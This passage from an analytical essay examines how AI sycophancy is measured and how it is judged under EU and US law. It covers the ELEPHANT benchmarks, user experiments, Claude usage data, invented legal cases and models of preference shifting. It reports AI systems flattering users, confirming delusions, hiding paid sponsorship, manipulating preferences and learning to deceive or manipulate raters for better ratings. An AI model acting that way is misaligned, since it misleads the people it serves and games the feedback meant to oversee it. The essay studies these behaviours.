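BASIL's measure of error doesn't account for this. Atwell and colleagues work out the rational belief from the evidence alone and use the same figure whether or not the user has stated an opinion. A model that moved sensibly to 0.78 would get an error of 0.08. The comparison with a stranger's opinion partly makes up for this, but it measures how far the model's belief moves rather than whether the move is rational. The measure could be extended by asking the model how often such users are right and including the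 answer in the calculation.

The method also tests only whether a model's probabilities fit together. A model that starts out 99% sure that the moon landings were faked, and updates consistently on every new piece of evidence, would get a perfect score.

### The neutral prompt is also a choice

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers word the question. Huang and colleagues presented the same situations to nine open-weight models in eight wordings. One was meant to be neutral, and another included a request to judge independently. In the other six, the user was certain, unsure, upset, seeking reassurance, backed by other people or facing criticism.

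On the unsupported statements, seeking reassurance raised the rate of agreement by 22 percentage points compared with the neutral wording, and asking for independent judgment lowered it by 20. On posts from people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, seeking reassurance raised the rate of siding with the user by 15 points, and asking for independent judgment lowered it by 4. Rephrasing these requests gave similar results. The effect of being upset was less stable, changing from slightly negative to slightly positive on the statements when the researchers rephrased the wording.

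A tester could reasonably treat the request for independent judgment as the neutral wording, because the official neutral version quotes the statements and so still contains the user's opinion. This change would increase the measured effect of seeking reassurance on agreement from 22 points to 42. But few people ask an assistant to judge independently, so that wording is a poor guide to ordinary use.

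Huang and colleagues also calculate a sensitivity score, the share of the 28 pairs of wordings on which the model's verdicts differ. If one of the eight wordings changes the verdict, 7 of the 28 pairs differ and the score is 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.57, when the verdicts split four and four. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.23 on the statements, roughly what it would score if one of the eight wordings changed the verdict on every statement. But a model that flatters everyone and a model that flatters no one both score 0, so the score means little without the rate on the neutral prompt.

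Developers may find it more useful to test the wordings users choose, in proportion to how often they choose them. They could then estimate how much sycophancy users encounter, which they can't do with a single neutral prompt.

### What a human adviser would say

Probabilities are of limited help when someone asks how to deal with a difficult colleague. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's. They define social sycophancy as preserving the user's "face" too much, using sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their test, ELEPHANT, includes 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and they put the same requests to eight models.

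| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

ELEPHANT also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. In the top comment, a person replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had not.

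Cheng and colleagues' later study, which found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, used three sets of prompts. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models endorsed the user 51% of the time on posts that the forum had condemned, and 47% of the time on statements describing harmful acts. The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. Only the first set compares models with people on an open question. The human rate for the second set is zero because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned, and the third set has no human replies.

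Using only posts where the forum condemned the poster also makes every disagreement with the forum look like flattery. A model with somewhat different moral views, or an erratic one, would clear some of those posters too. Researchers can tell the difference by including posts where the forum sided with the poster, and ELEPHANT has 2,000 of them. An erratic model would condemn many of those posters, while a sycophantic one would condemn hardly any.

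### Are human advisers a good standard?

People flatter each other too, so a model can match human advisers and still be sycophantic. In these studies, though, the advisers may have been unusually blunt, because the replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, whose writers don't have to see the person again. Friends would probably offer reassurance far more often than 22% of the time, and the models would look less sycophantic compared with them. Cheng and colleagues got similar results on the forum posts when they used paid online workers as judges, but those workers were also strangers.

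Users may also want support, and giving it isn't always a fault. In one ELEPHANT example, a person asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back, and a model replies that it's understandable to feel anxious. ELEPHANT counts this reply as sycophantic, though nothing in it is false and it may well help. In another example, someone describes a partner who has started vaping and seems to lie about everything. ELEPHANT counts the human answer, "End it", as the one that isn't sycophantic, though it recommends a drastic step based on a few sentences from one side.

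Cheng, Yu and colleagues say they don't regard the human answer as the truth. Their figures are good evidence that models comfort and hedge much more than these advisers do. Calling the difference *excessive* requires a further argument about what the user needed.

### Did the user's judgment change?

Cheng and colleagues also ran three randomised experiments on how sycophantic answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, then read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and control groups on seven-point scales.

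| Experiment | People | Control | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | Critical reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | Critical reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | Critical assistant | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of the control group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not significantly change its influence on these judgments.

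All three experiments used a critical control rather than a neutral one. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the control assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint. The sycophantic assistant was fairly realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, but hardly anyone uses an assistant like the control.

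Without ratings from people who had talked to nobody, it is impossible to tell which assistant moved people. In the live chat, the reported 25% difference implies average ratings of about 4.2 with the critical assistant and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. The critical assistant caused the whole difference if people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves 5.2, and the sycophantic one caused it if they would have rated themselves 4.2.

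In the imagined disputes, the critical replies at least agreed with an outside verdict. Nobody had judged the disputes in the live chat, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous. The critical assistant may therefore have persuaded some participants to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

The researchers explain that they had no neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that had no chat would avoid this problem. Those participants could spend the same time writing about their dispute, and their ratings would show what people think after reflecting on it on their own.

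### Experiments with other controls

Conlon and Schwardmann, whose chatbot pushed people towards their initial leanings but made them somewhat more accurate, compared people who decided alone with people who used an ordinary chatbot and people who used a more sycophantic one. These three groups let researchers separate the effect of consulting a chatbot from the effect of making it more sycophantic.

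*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) used a less sycophantic chatbot as the control and judged beliefs against a quiz with correct answers. Novices working on problem-solving tasks rated their confidence in a series of statements before and after using a chatbot. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the less sycophantic one. The difference was statistically significant, but the test counted 576 ratings, and ratings by the same person are not independent. This is good evidence of the harm in the shopper's case, where a mistaken belief survives because the assistant doesn't challenge it. A study that recorded only changes of mind would miss that harm.

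*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why sycophancy can mislead even a rational user. In its experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot that gave confirming feedback, disconfirming feedback or its default feedback. Including the default chatbot lets us see how close its ordinary behaviour is to deliberate flattery.

Suppose a user thinks that the rule is "even numbers" when it is really "any whole number". A sycophantic chatbot offers 4, then 10, then 36, all of which fit the real rule. If the user assumes that the chatbot picks examples at random, each even number doubles the odds in favour of her theory, because only half of all whole numbers are even. After five examples the odds have risen 32-fold, though she has learned nothing. Her arithmetic is correct, but she doesn't know that the chatbot chose the examples to fit her theory.

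### Distortion in real conversations

Experiments last minutes and use disputes or puzzles that researchers chose. *Who's in Charge?* covers about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations so no researcher had to read them.

The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. Neither a change in behaviour nor deference to advice is enough by itself.

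Since transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the study mainly measures *potential* for distortion. The potential is severe for beliefs if the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, for values if the user systematically handed moral judgments to the AI, and for actions if the user left many decisions to it. The researchers separately looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

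| What is distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The first rate comes from Anthropic's summary of the study and matches the paper's 0.076%. The other two come from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, and fall within the paper's range. The researchers also looked for signs in conversations with moderate potential, so the last column is not a subset of the middle one.

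These rates are low, but they are averages that include many conversations about programming and other technical work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

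Sycophancy was the most common way conversations could distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, the AI replied "CONFIRMED" as users described elaborate plots against them. But counting such conversations, like counting dark patterns on websites, doesn't show how many beliefs or decisions changed.

The signs of actual distortion come closer to that, but they probably miss many cases. A user who sent an AI-written message and later felt "it wasn't me" is counted only if she returned to the same conversation to say so. Most people who adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so they saw nothing to regret.

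The study also has no group of similar people who didn't use Claude. Someone who asks an assistant whether the neighbours are spying on him already suspects it. Without the assistant, he might have dropped the idea or found a forum that encouraged it more. The transcripts can show that the assistant failed to correct him, but not what he would have believed otherwise.

### What users would want on reflection

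The best way to account for users wanting support is to compare the assistant's answer with the one they would want on reflection, if they knew how the assistant produced its answer. Suppose two people describe the same quarrel to an assistant. One has already decided to apologise and wants some comfort first. The other wants to know whether she should apologise. A warm reply that takes the user's side may be right for the first person but useless to the second.

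This standard permits kindness and still explains what is wrong with much sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues argue that people seek advice partly to get a perspective that challenges their own. Their participants described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People who believed they were getting an independent opinion would presumably object if they learned that the assistant had been instructed to take their side.

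It is hard to find out what people would want, because the obvious evidence is their ratings, and they rate flattering answers highly. In the experiments on disputes, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. But the control replies were critical, so the results don't show that people who preferred an assistant that took their side to one that condemned them would also prefer it to a fair one.

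Ratings from real use have a different weakness: they can reflect a mistake that the user has discovered, but not one that she still believes. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The rate was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that the AI had actually distorted users' actions or value judgments. But it was still above average where users had come to believe something false.

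People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the average ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large. But people can recognise flattery without objecting to it, and some users may knowingly enjoy it.

Developers could ask users in advance whether they want comfort, criticism or a balanced view, and compare the answers with that request. Researchers could also show people a flattering and a balanced answer to their own question, explain how the assistant produced each, and ask which they would have preferred. Both methods would be better than relying on thumbs-up ratings, though long use of a flattering assistant could affect what people ask for.

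Neither method works well for someone who is convinced that there is a plot against him. He will sincerely ask for confirmation, and he may reject the balanced answer even after a full explanation. What he would want if he understood his situation depends on whether the plot exists, so the assistant's reply has to be judged against the facts.

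## How would the legal tests apply to an AI assistant?

When an assistant confirms a false belief, its answer is bad but not necessarily illegal. In the EU, a regulator could act against a manipulative assistant under consumer law or the 2024 AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

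The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that those people would not otherwise have taken.
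4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition comes almost word for word from the definition of material distortion in consumer law. The rest of the ban is different.

| | Consumer law | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour | Consumers | "a person or a group of persons" |
| Which decisions | Transactional decisions | Any decision |
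| Method | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practices | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Harm | No proof needed | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The Commission first proposed a much narrower ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that proposal covered subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. Later changes added manipulative and deceptive techniques, effects on groups, and unintended distortion. These additions make the ban relevant to assistants, since few complaints about chatbots concern hidden images.

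### Three versions of "otherwise"

The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, describe the undisturbed choice in at least three ways. For deceptive chatbots, they refer to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the system or its deceptive content. For manipulative techniques, they refer to decisions people would not normally have made without those techniques. To distinguish manipulation from persuasion, they refer to decisions people might not have made if they had been "fully aware of the influences at play".

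An experimenter would need a different control group for each legal test. The first group could have no assistant, the second would have the same assistant without the manipulative technique, and the third would have the manipulative assistant along with an explanation of what it was doing. An assistant that changed people's minds with good arguments would have a large effect compared with the first group and none compared with the second. The second comparison fits Article 5(1)(a) best, because the article requires the technique to cause the decision, and many other parts of a conversation might cause it instead.

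The Commission also sets a higher standard for an informed decision than consumer law does. The person should understand the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about laptops meets that standard but, as in consumer law, ignorance is not a distortion unless the technique caused it.

The Commission uses the "average" individual in the group that the system targets or affects as the default reference person, to keep the AI Act consistent with consumer law. If that perspective proves difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, an authority can examine the effect on specific individuals. This would help with the assistant that had ten sales pitches, each of which worked on a different tenth of shoppers. A consumer lawyer has to stretch the concept of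 the average consumer to cover that assistant, but the AI Act refers to "a person", so an authority can consider one shopper and the pitch she heard.

The drawback is that somebody has to work out what that one shopper would have done. The Commission reduces this burden by requiring only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distortion. The effects need not have happened yet if there is enough indication that they are likely. Authorities can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about the system's real-world effects, so a good randomised experiment would be relevant evidence.

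By analogy with consumer law, the Commission reads Article 5(1)(a) as covering techniques that are likely to distort behaviour, even if they haven't been shown to do so. A company could challenge this reading because the article applies the words "reasonably likely" to the harm, but refers to techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour, "thereby causing" a decision. The company could also cite the Commission's own statement that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The analogy is reasonable, but only the CJEU can settle the question.

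The ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it does not mention impairing anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, these people's ability to do so is already reduced. Loneliness alone doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

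### Manipulation that nobody intended

In the Commission's reading, the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. For example, a system can learn these techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because manipulating the people who judged its answers earned it better ratings. Systems can similarly learn to deceive if deception improves their performance on the task.

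But the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. It treats made-up facts similarly, so a chatbot that occasionally invents something may fall outside the ban, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

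It is hard to tell where learned manipulation ends and incidental manipulation begins. Suppose a model flatters users because they gave flattering answers higher ratings during training. Nobody planned the flattery, but training rewarded it, so it isn't an accident in the way a stray wrong date is. The company's precautions will probably matter more than whether the manipulation is labelled learned or incidental. A company has a good defence if it tested for flattery before release, trained against it and fixed what it found, but not if it released the model because it noticed that flattered users came back more often.

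The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) describes two new bans in Article 5, on systems that create intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that create child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns manipulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, which may matter for assistants that operate across the EU.

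### A recommendation with a hidden sponsor

The two cases that follow are invented. The conclusions about them are analysis, not a report of what any court has decided.

In the first case, 100 shoppers ask an assistant which laptop to buy. A manufacturer pays the assistant's operator to promote its €900 model. The assistant recommends that model to everyone without mentioning the payment, although a €750 laptop would suit them equally well. Suppose their purchases would vary as follows:

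| What the assistant does | Shoppers who buy the €900 laptop |
|---|---|
| Recommends it and hides the payment | 60 |
| Recommends it and discloses the payment | 50 |
| Gives the answer it would have given without the payment | 25 |

Buying a laptop is plainly a transactional decision. Clicking through to the manufacturer's shop is one too, if the CJEU's reasoning about entering a supermarket applies online. The reference person under consumer law is the average consumer, or the average member of a narrower group if the operator aims the recommendation at that group.

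As with cookie banners, the baseline depends on the accusation. If the complaint is that the operator hid the payment, the natural comparison is with the same recommendation, clearly labeled as sponsored, and the effect is 10 purchases. If the complaint is that the operator let a sponsor decide what the assistant said was best for the shopper, the natural comparison is with the unsponsored answer, and the effect is 35 purchases. An operator would prefer the first comparison because it treats the biased recommendation as part of the baseline.

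Consumer law mostly supports the complaint about hiding. Under the 2005 Directive, failing to make a commercial purpose clear is a misleading omission if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The Directive's blacklist also includes search results that conceal paid adverts or payments for a higher ranking. If a court treated the assistant's answer as a set of search results, the authority would not have to show any effect on shoppers. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the court that the average consumer would probably have decided differently with a label. A difference of 10 purchases in 100 would help its case but not settle it, because the test is not statistical.

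An authority should be able to find evidence fairly easily in the contract with the manufacturer, the instructions or software that gave its laptop priority, and the records of the assistant's answers. The operator may also have tested how labels affect sales. The authority could commission an experiment like Salvi and colleagues' study of e-books, but with the label shown before people choose.

The AI Act fits this case much less well. Hiding the payment could count as a deceptive technique, and the purchases could show a material distortion, but each shopper's loss is small. If 35 of 100 shoppers each pay €150 more than they otherwise would have, they lose €5,250 in total. With a million shoppers and the same proportion affected, the total would be €52.5 million. The Commission lists the number of people affected as one factor in whether harm is significant, but also writes that the effects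 on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". Paying an extra €150 for a working laptop probably doesn't meet that standard.

The same technique could break the ban if the sponsored product were ruinous. The Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. It also says that ordinary lawful advertising, including AI-personalised advertising, is not manipulative in itself.

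### Praise for a bad business plan

In the second case, a woman shows a free assistant her plan for a shop and asks whether it is any good. She has forgotten to include the rent. The assistant calls the plan outstanding. She keeps chatting with the assistant about it for three weeks. She then invests €40,000, which is most of her savings, and the shop fails.

The investment caused the loss, but it is probably not a transactional decision, because she put the money into her own business and bought nothing from the company behind the assistant. She also may not count as a consumer when she asks for business advice, since consumer law protects people acting outside their trade or profession.

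Her decision to keep using the assistant is more likely to count as a transactional decision, even though the assistant was free. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would confirm that continued use counts. If she had paid for a subscription to get more help with the plan, that would clearly count. Consumer law could therefore apply to three weeks of chatting or a €20 subscription but do little about the €40,000.

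For the chatting, the reference person is again the average consumer, and the question is whether she would have stopped sooner if the assistant had flattered her less. The answer is unclear, because someone who learns that her plan omits the rent might close the app or might spend another month using it to fix the plan.

Article 5(1)(a) covers any decision, so it covers the investment, and losing most of one's savings is a good candidate for significant harm. The difficulty is in showing that the praise caused it. Suppose that 100 people have similarly flawed plans:

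| What happens | People who invest |
|---|---|
| The assistant praises the plan | 45 |
| They use no assistant | 40 |
| The assistant helps with the wording and gives no opinion | 38 |
| The assistant points out the missing rent | 10 |

The praise leads to 5 more investments than having no assistant, 7 more than an assistant that withholds its opinion, and 35 more than one that gives a frank answer. Most of these people already liked their plans, so most of the damage comes from not correcting them.

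The legal baseline is what would have happened without the technique. If the woman had only asked the assistant to fix her spelling, the baseline would be an assistant that gave no opinion, and the effect of the praise would be small. But she asked whether the plan was any good. An honest assistant has to answer that, so a frank answer is the more natural comparison. A regulator should therefore look at what users asked for before choosing a control. The company will reply that Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation and doesn't require anyone to give good business advice, and a court might well agree if the assistant had merely overlooked the rent. The case against the company is stronger if the model tends to praise plans regardless of their content.

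The choice of reference person is also less clear than in the first case. The authority could consider the average person who asks the assistant for business advice, or it could consider this woman, because the assistant wrote its praise in response to her plan and what she had told it about herself.

Her chat log would be the obvious evidence. It would show that the praise came before the investment, but not that she invested because of it. Her messages might help settle that. If she told the assistant on the first day that she had already signed a lease, the praise probably made little difference. But if she wrote that she would drop the idea unless the assistant thought it would work, the evidence that the praise led her to invest is much stronger.

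An authority could also look for the company's tests of how often the model flatters people, and for any comparison of how long people use more and less flattering versions. The most useful evidence would be an experiment in which people with flawed plans talk to either version and then decide how much of a given sum to invest. The control should be a fair answer, not the harshly critical one used in several sycophancy experiments.

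The company could argue that the loss had causes outside its control. The Commission excludes distortion and harm from external factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. If the shop failed because the street flooded, the assistant's praise is hardly to blame for the loss. But neither the plan nor the answer included the rent, and a company that offers business advice can foresee that some users will act on it.

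### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The AI Act also uses the average consumer in a rule that doesn't involve choosing a baseline. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to an average person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the average-person standard comes from consumer law.

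A company first works out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not have in mind. It then considers how well informed and observant the average member of that audience is. A company doesn't need to tell professional programmers that their coding assistant is an AI. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, its average member will be less well informed and observant, so less will be obvious to them.

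The Commission then applies a stricter standard than the usual average-consumer test. If the public can use a system, including vulnerable people for whom its nature is less obvious, the company can't rely on the exception. In practice, the most easily confused users determine the result. It is still easy for companies to comply, because a short notice is enough in most cases. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, chatbots that recommend products in online shops generally need one.

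The authority only has to ask whether the average person would have "almost no doubt" that they were talking to an AI, not what anyone would have bought or believed without the notice.

Such a notice would not solve the problem in either of the invented cases. The laptop shoppers would know they were talking to an AI, but not that a manufacturer was paying for its advice. The woman with the business plan presumably knew too, and may have trusted the praise more because she thought a machine had no reason to flatter her. The Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful under the rest of the Act, and that the consumer rules on misleading practices still apply. It also expects repeated reminders in riskier situations, such as financial advice or conversations with people in emotional distress.

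### Lawsuits in the United States

American states have begun to use their consumer protection laws against chatbots. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to draw users into ever longer conversations "regardless of truth or safety", because these provide training data and sell subscriptions. Florida would have to prove these allegations.

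Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's and uses the same reference person, a consumer acting reasonably. The complaint applies the test mainly to OpenAI's public statements, such as its assurances that ChatGPT is safe and can handle complex tasks. This implies a comparison with a consumer who had heard the truth about the product before using it. Florida also treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language as a false claim to have human characteristics. Isolating the effect of that language would require a comparison with the same chatbot in a more mechanical manner.

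For features that encourage compulsive use, the complaint relies on a separate rule against unfair practices. Under one version of the test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The state does not have to show that anyone would have chosen differently, but it does have to show that the product caused the injury, which requires some idea of what would have happened to the same people without the product.

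Some of the complaint's figures are weak evidence on that point. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". Without knowing what the users asked, we can't tell how often "no" would have been the right answer.

The complaint's account of Allan Brooks is more useful, and it resembles the case of the business plan. Brooks, who had not finished high school, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him it was. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Those figures measure only how the model behaved. But ChatGPT also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he immediately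 bought one. The obvious comparison for that specific purchase is what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him the theory was worthless.

Brooks is also suing OpenAI himself. His lawyers' *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) emphasises that he had no history of mental illness before the crisis he blames on ChatGPT. This makes his own earlier condition the baseline. The complaint also objects that OpenAI gave consumers no warning, which suggests a second baseline, a user who knew the risks. His earlier condition is easier to document, but OpenAI could argue that it might have changed for other reasons. Using the second baseline would isolate the effect of a warning, but nobody can observe how Brooks would have responded to one.

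AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that at least eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege, among other things, that its chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) adds that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. That average is weak evidence about harm, since a few teenagers could be using it for hours while most use it briefly for homework.

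The choice of reference person may matter a good deal in these cases. If only unusually fragile people were harmed, OpenAI could argue that a consumer acting reasonably would not have been misled. According to a letter on the Iowa Attorney General's website, sycophantic and delusional answers have also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", which would weaken this argument. But a court may find that even a healthy person who came to believe a chatbot's fantasies was not acting reasonably. Florida's rule on unfair practices avoids part of that problem, because the question there is whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury, and someone who had no warning can argue that they couldn't.

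## What if the AI has changed the preferences used as the baseline?

Suppose Nina, who runs a small online shop, starts using an AI assistant in January to plan her week. At the time, her friends matter more to her than the shop. The assistant praises her whenever she works late and says little about her evenings out. By July, she sincerely cares more about the shop. She sees her friends half as often and is glad of the change, which would have horrified her in January.

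Nina isn't mistaken about any fact, so asking what she would choose if informed doesn't help much. Her undisturbed choice is also hard to measure. If a researcher takes the assistant away for a weekend in July, Nina will probably still spend it working, because she keeps her new preferences, and the researcher would find no effect. Her approval can't settle the matter either, since the assistant may have caused that too.

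### Comparing people with users of a random feed

Some of the first formal work on this problem was about recommender systems, the programs that choose what a video site or social network shows. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement can increase it by changing users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy or predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating such changes before a company releases a system. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender.

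The researchers compare the result with two baselines, the users' initial preferences and the preferences the same users would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts. The random feed is a practical substitute for their ideal baseline, in which people could see all the content and choose freely.

To measure the gap, they use different sets of preferences to score the items that users chose. The table shows the average totals for simulated users.

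| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users developed with this recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scores highest of the three when judged by the preferences it produced, and lowest when judged by either baseline. The researchers trained the last version to score well on all three rows, so its high scores against the baselines are unsurprising. Its loss of about 30% of the engagement is a more useful result. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain from manipulating people, so the figures show that the method can detect a shift, but not how much real recommenders change anyone.

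The random baseline is hard to apply to assistants because an assistant that answered at random would be useless, whereas people can still use a random feed. Researchers would need another reference, such as an assistant that helps Nina plan her week without praising any of it.

### When each version of a person wants something different

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if it can change them. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI that acts step by step. In the ordinary version, taking action a in situation s earns a reward R(s, a), and the function R never changes.

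The model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a), which is how someone in state of mind θ rates action a in situation s. Each action can change θ as well as s. The model defines influence relative to a baseline, which is how θ would have developed if the AI had done nothing throughout. This baseline determines what counts as influence, but not which influence is bad.

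In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next round. If it does nothing, he goes back to normal. He rates each action as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there are three rounds and Bob starts out ordinary. The best policy depends on whose ratings count:

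| Standard | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob at the start rates every round | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Current: Bob rates each round as he is at the time | 30 | 100 | Show them |
| Final: Bob at the end rates every round | 30 | 300 | Show them |
| Timeless, if ordinary Bob is the "true" one | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Timeless, if the conspiracy theorist is | −300 | 300 | Show them |

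Under the current standard, the AI loses 100 in the first round, when Bob still objects, and gains 100 in each of the next two. With only two rounds, showing the theories would total 0 and doing nothing 20, so the AI would leave Bob alone. Under the final standard, converting Bob scores better even in a single round, because only the converted Bob's ratings count.

Most people would probably prefer the initial standard here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he meets the AI, then under that standard the AI should keep him one, even if he starts to lose interest. The standard also fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

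The timeless standard avoids these problems only if somebody can say which preferences are the true ones.

Carroll and colleagues test four more standards. The first uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, but it also pushes Derek into poetry. Under the second, the AI looks only one round ahead, which doesn't save Derek either. Under the third, the AI serves current preferences but may not change how they would naturally develop. Under the fourth, the researchers' own proposal, the AI may act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as inaction. The last two standards are cautious, and each protects both Bob and Derek.

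They may be too cautious, though, as the case of Diana suggests. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the ratings can't treat them differently. If it stops an AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

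Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit undesirable influence or forbid too much. Their examples prove that each standard can fail, but not that it would fail often. The current standard also adds up ratings from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale, an assumption they acknowledge is contested. If ordinary Bob's objection counted for −300 instead of −100, an AI following the same standard would leave him alone for all three rounds.

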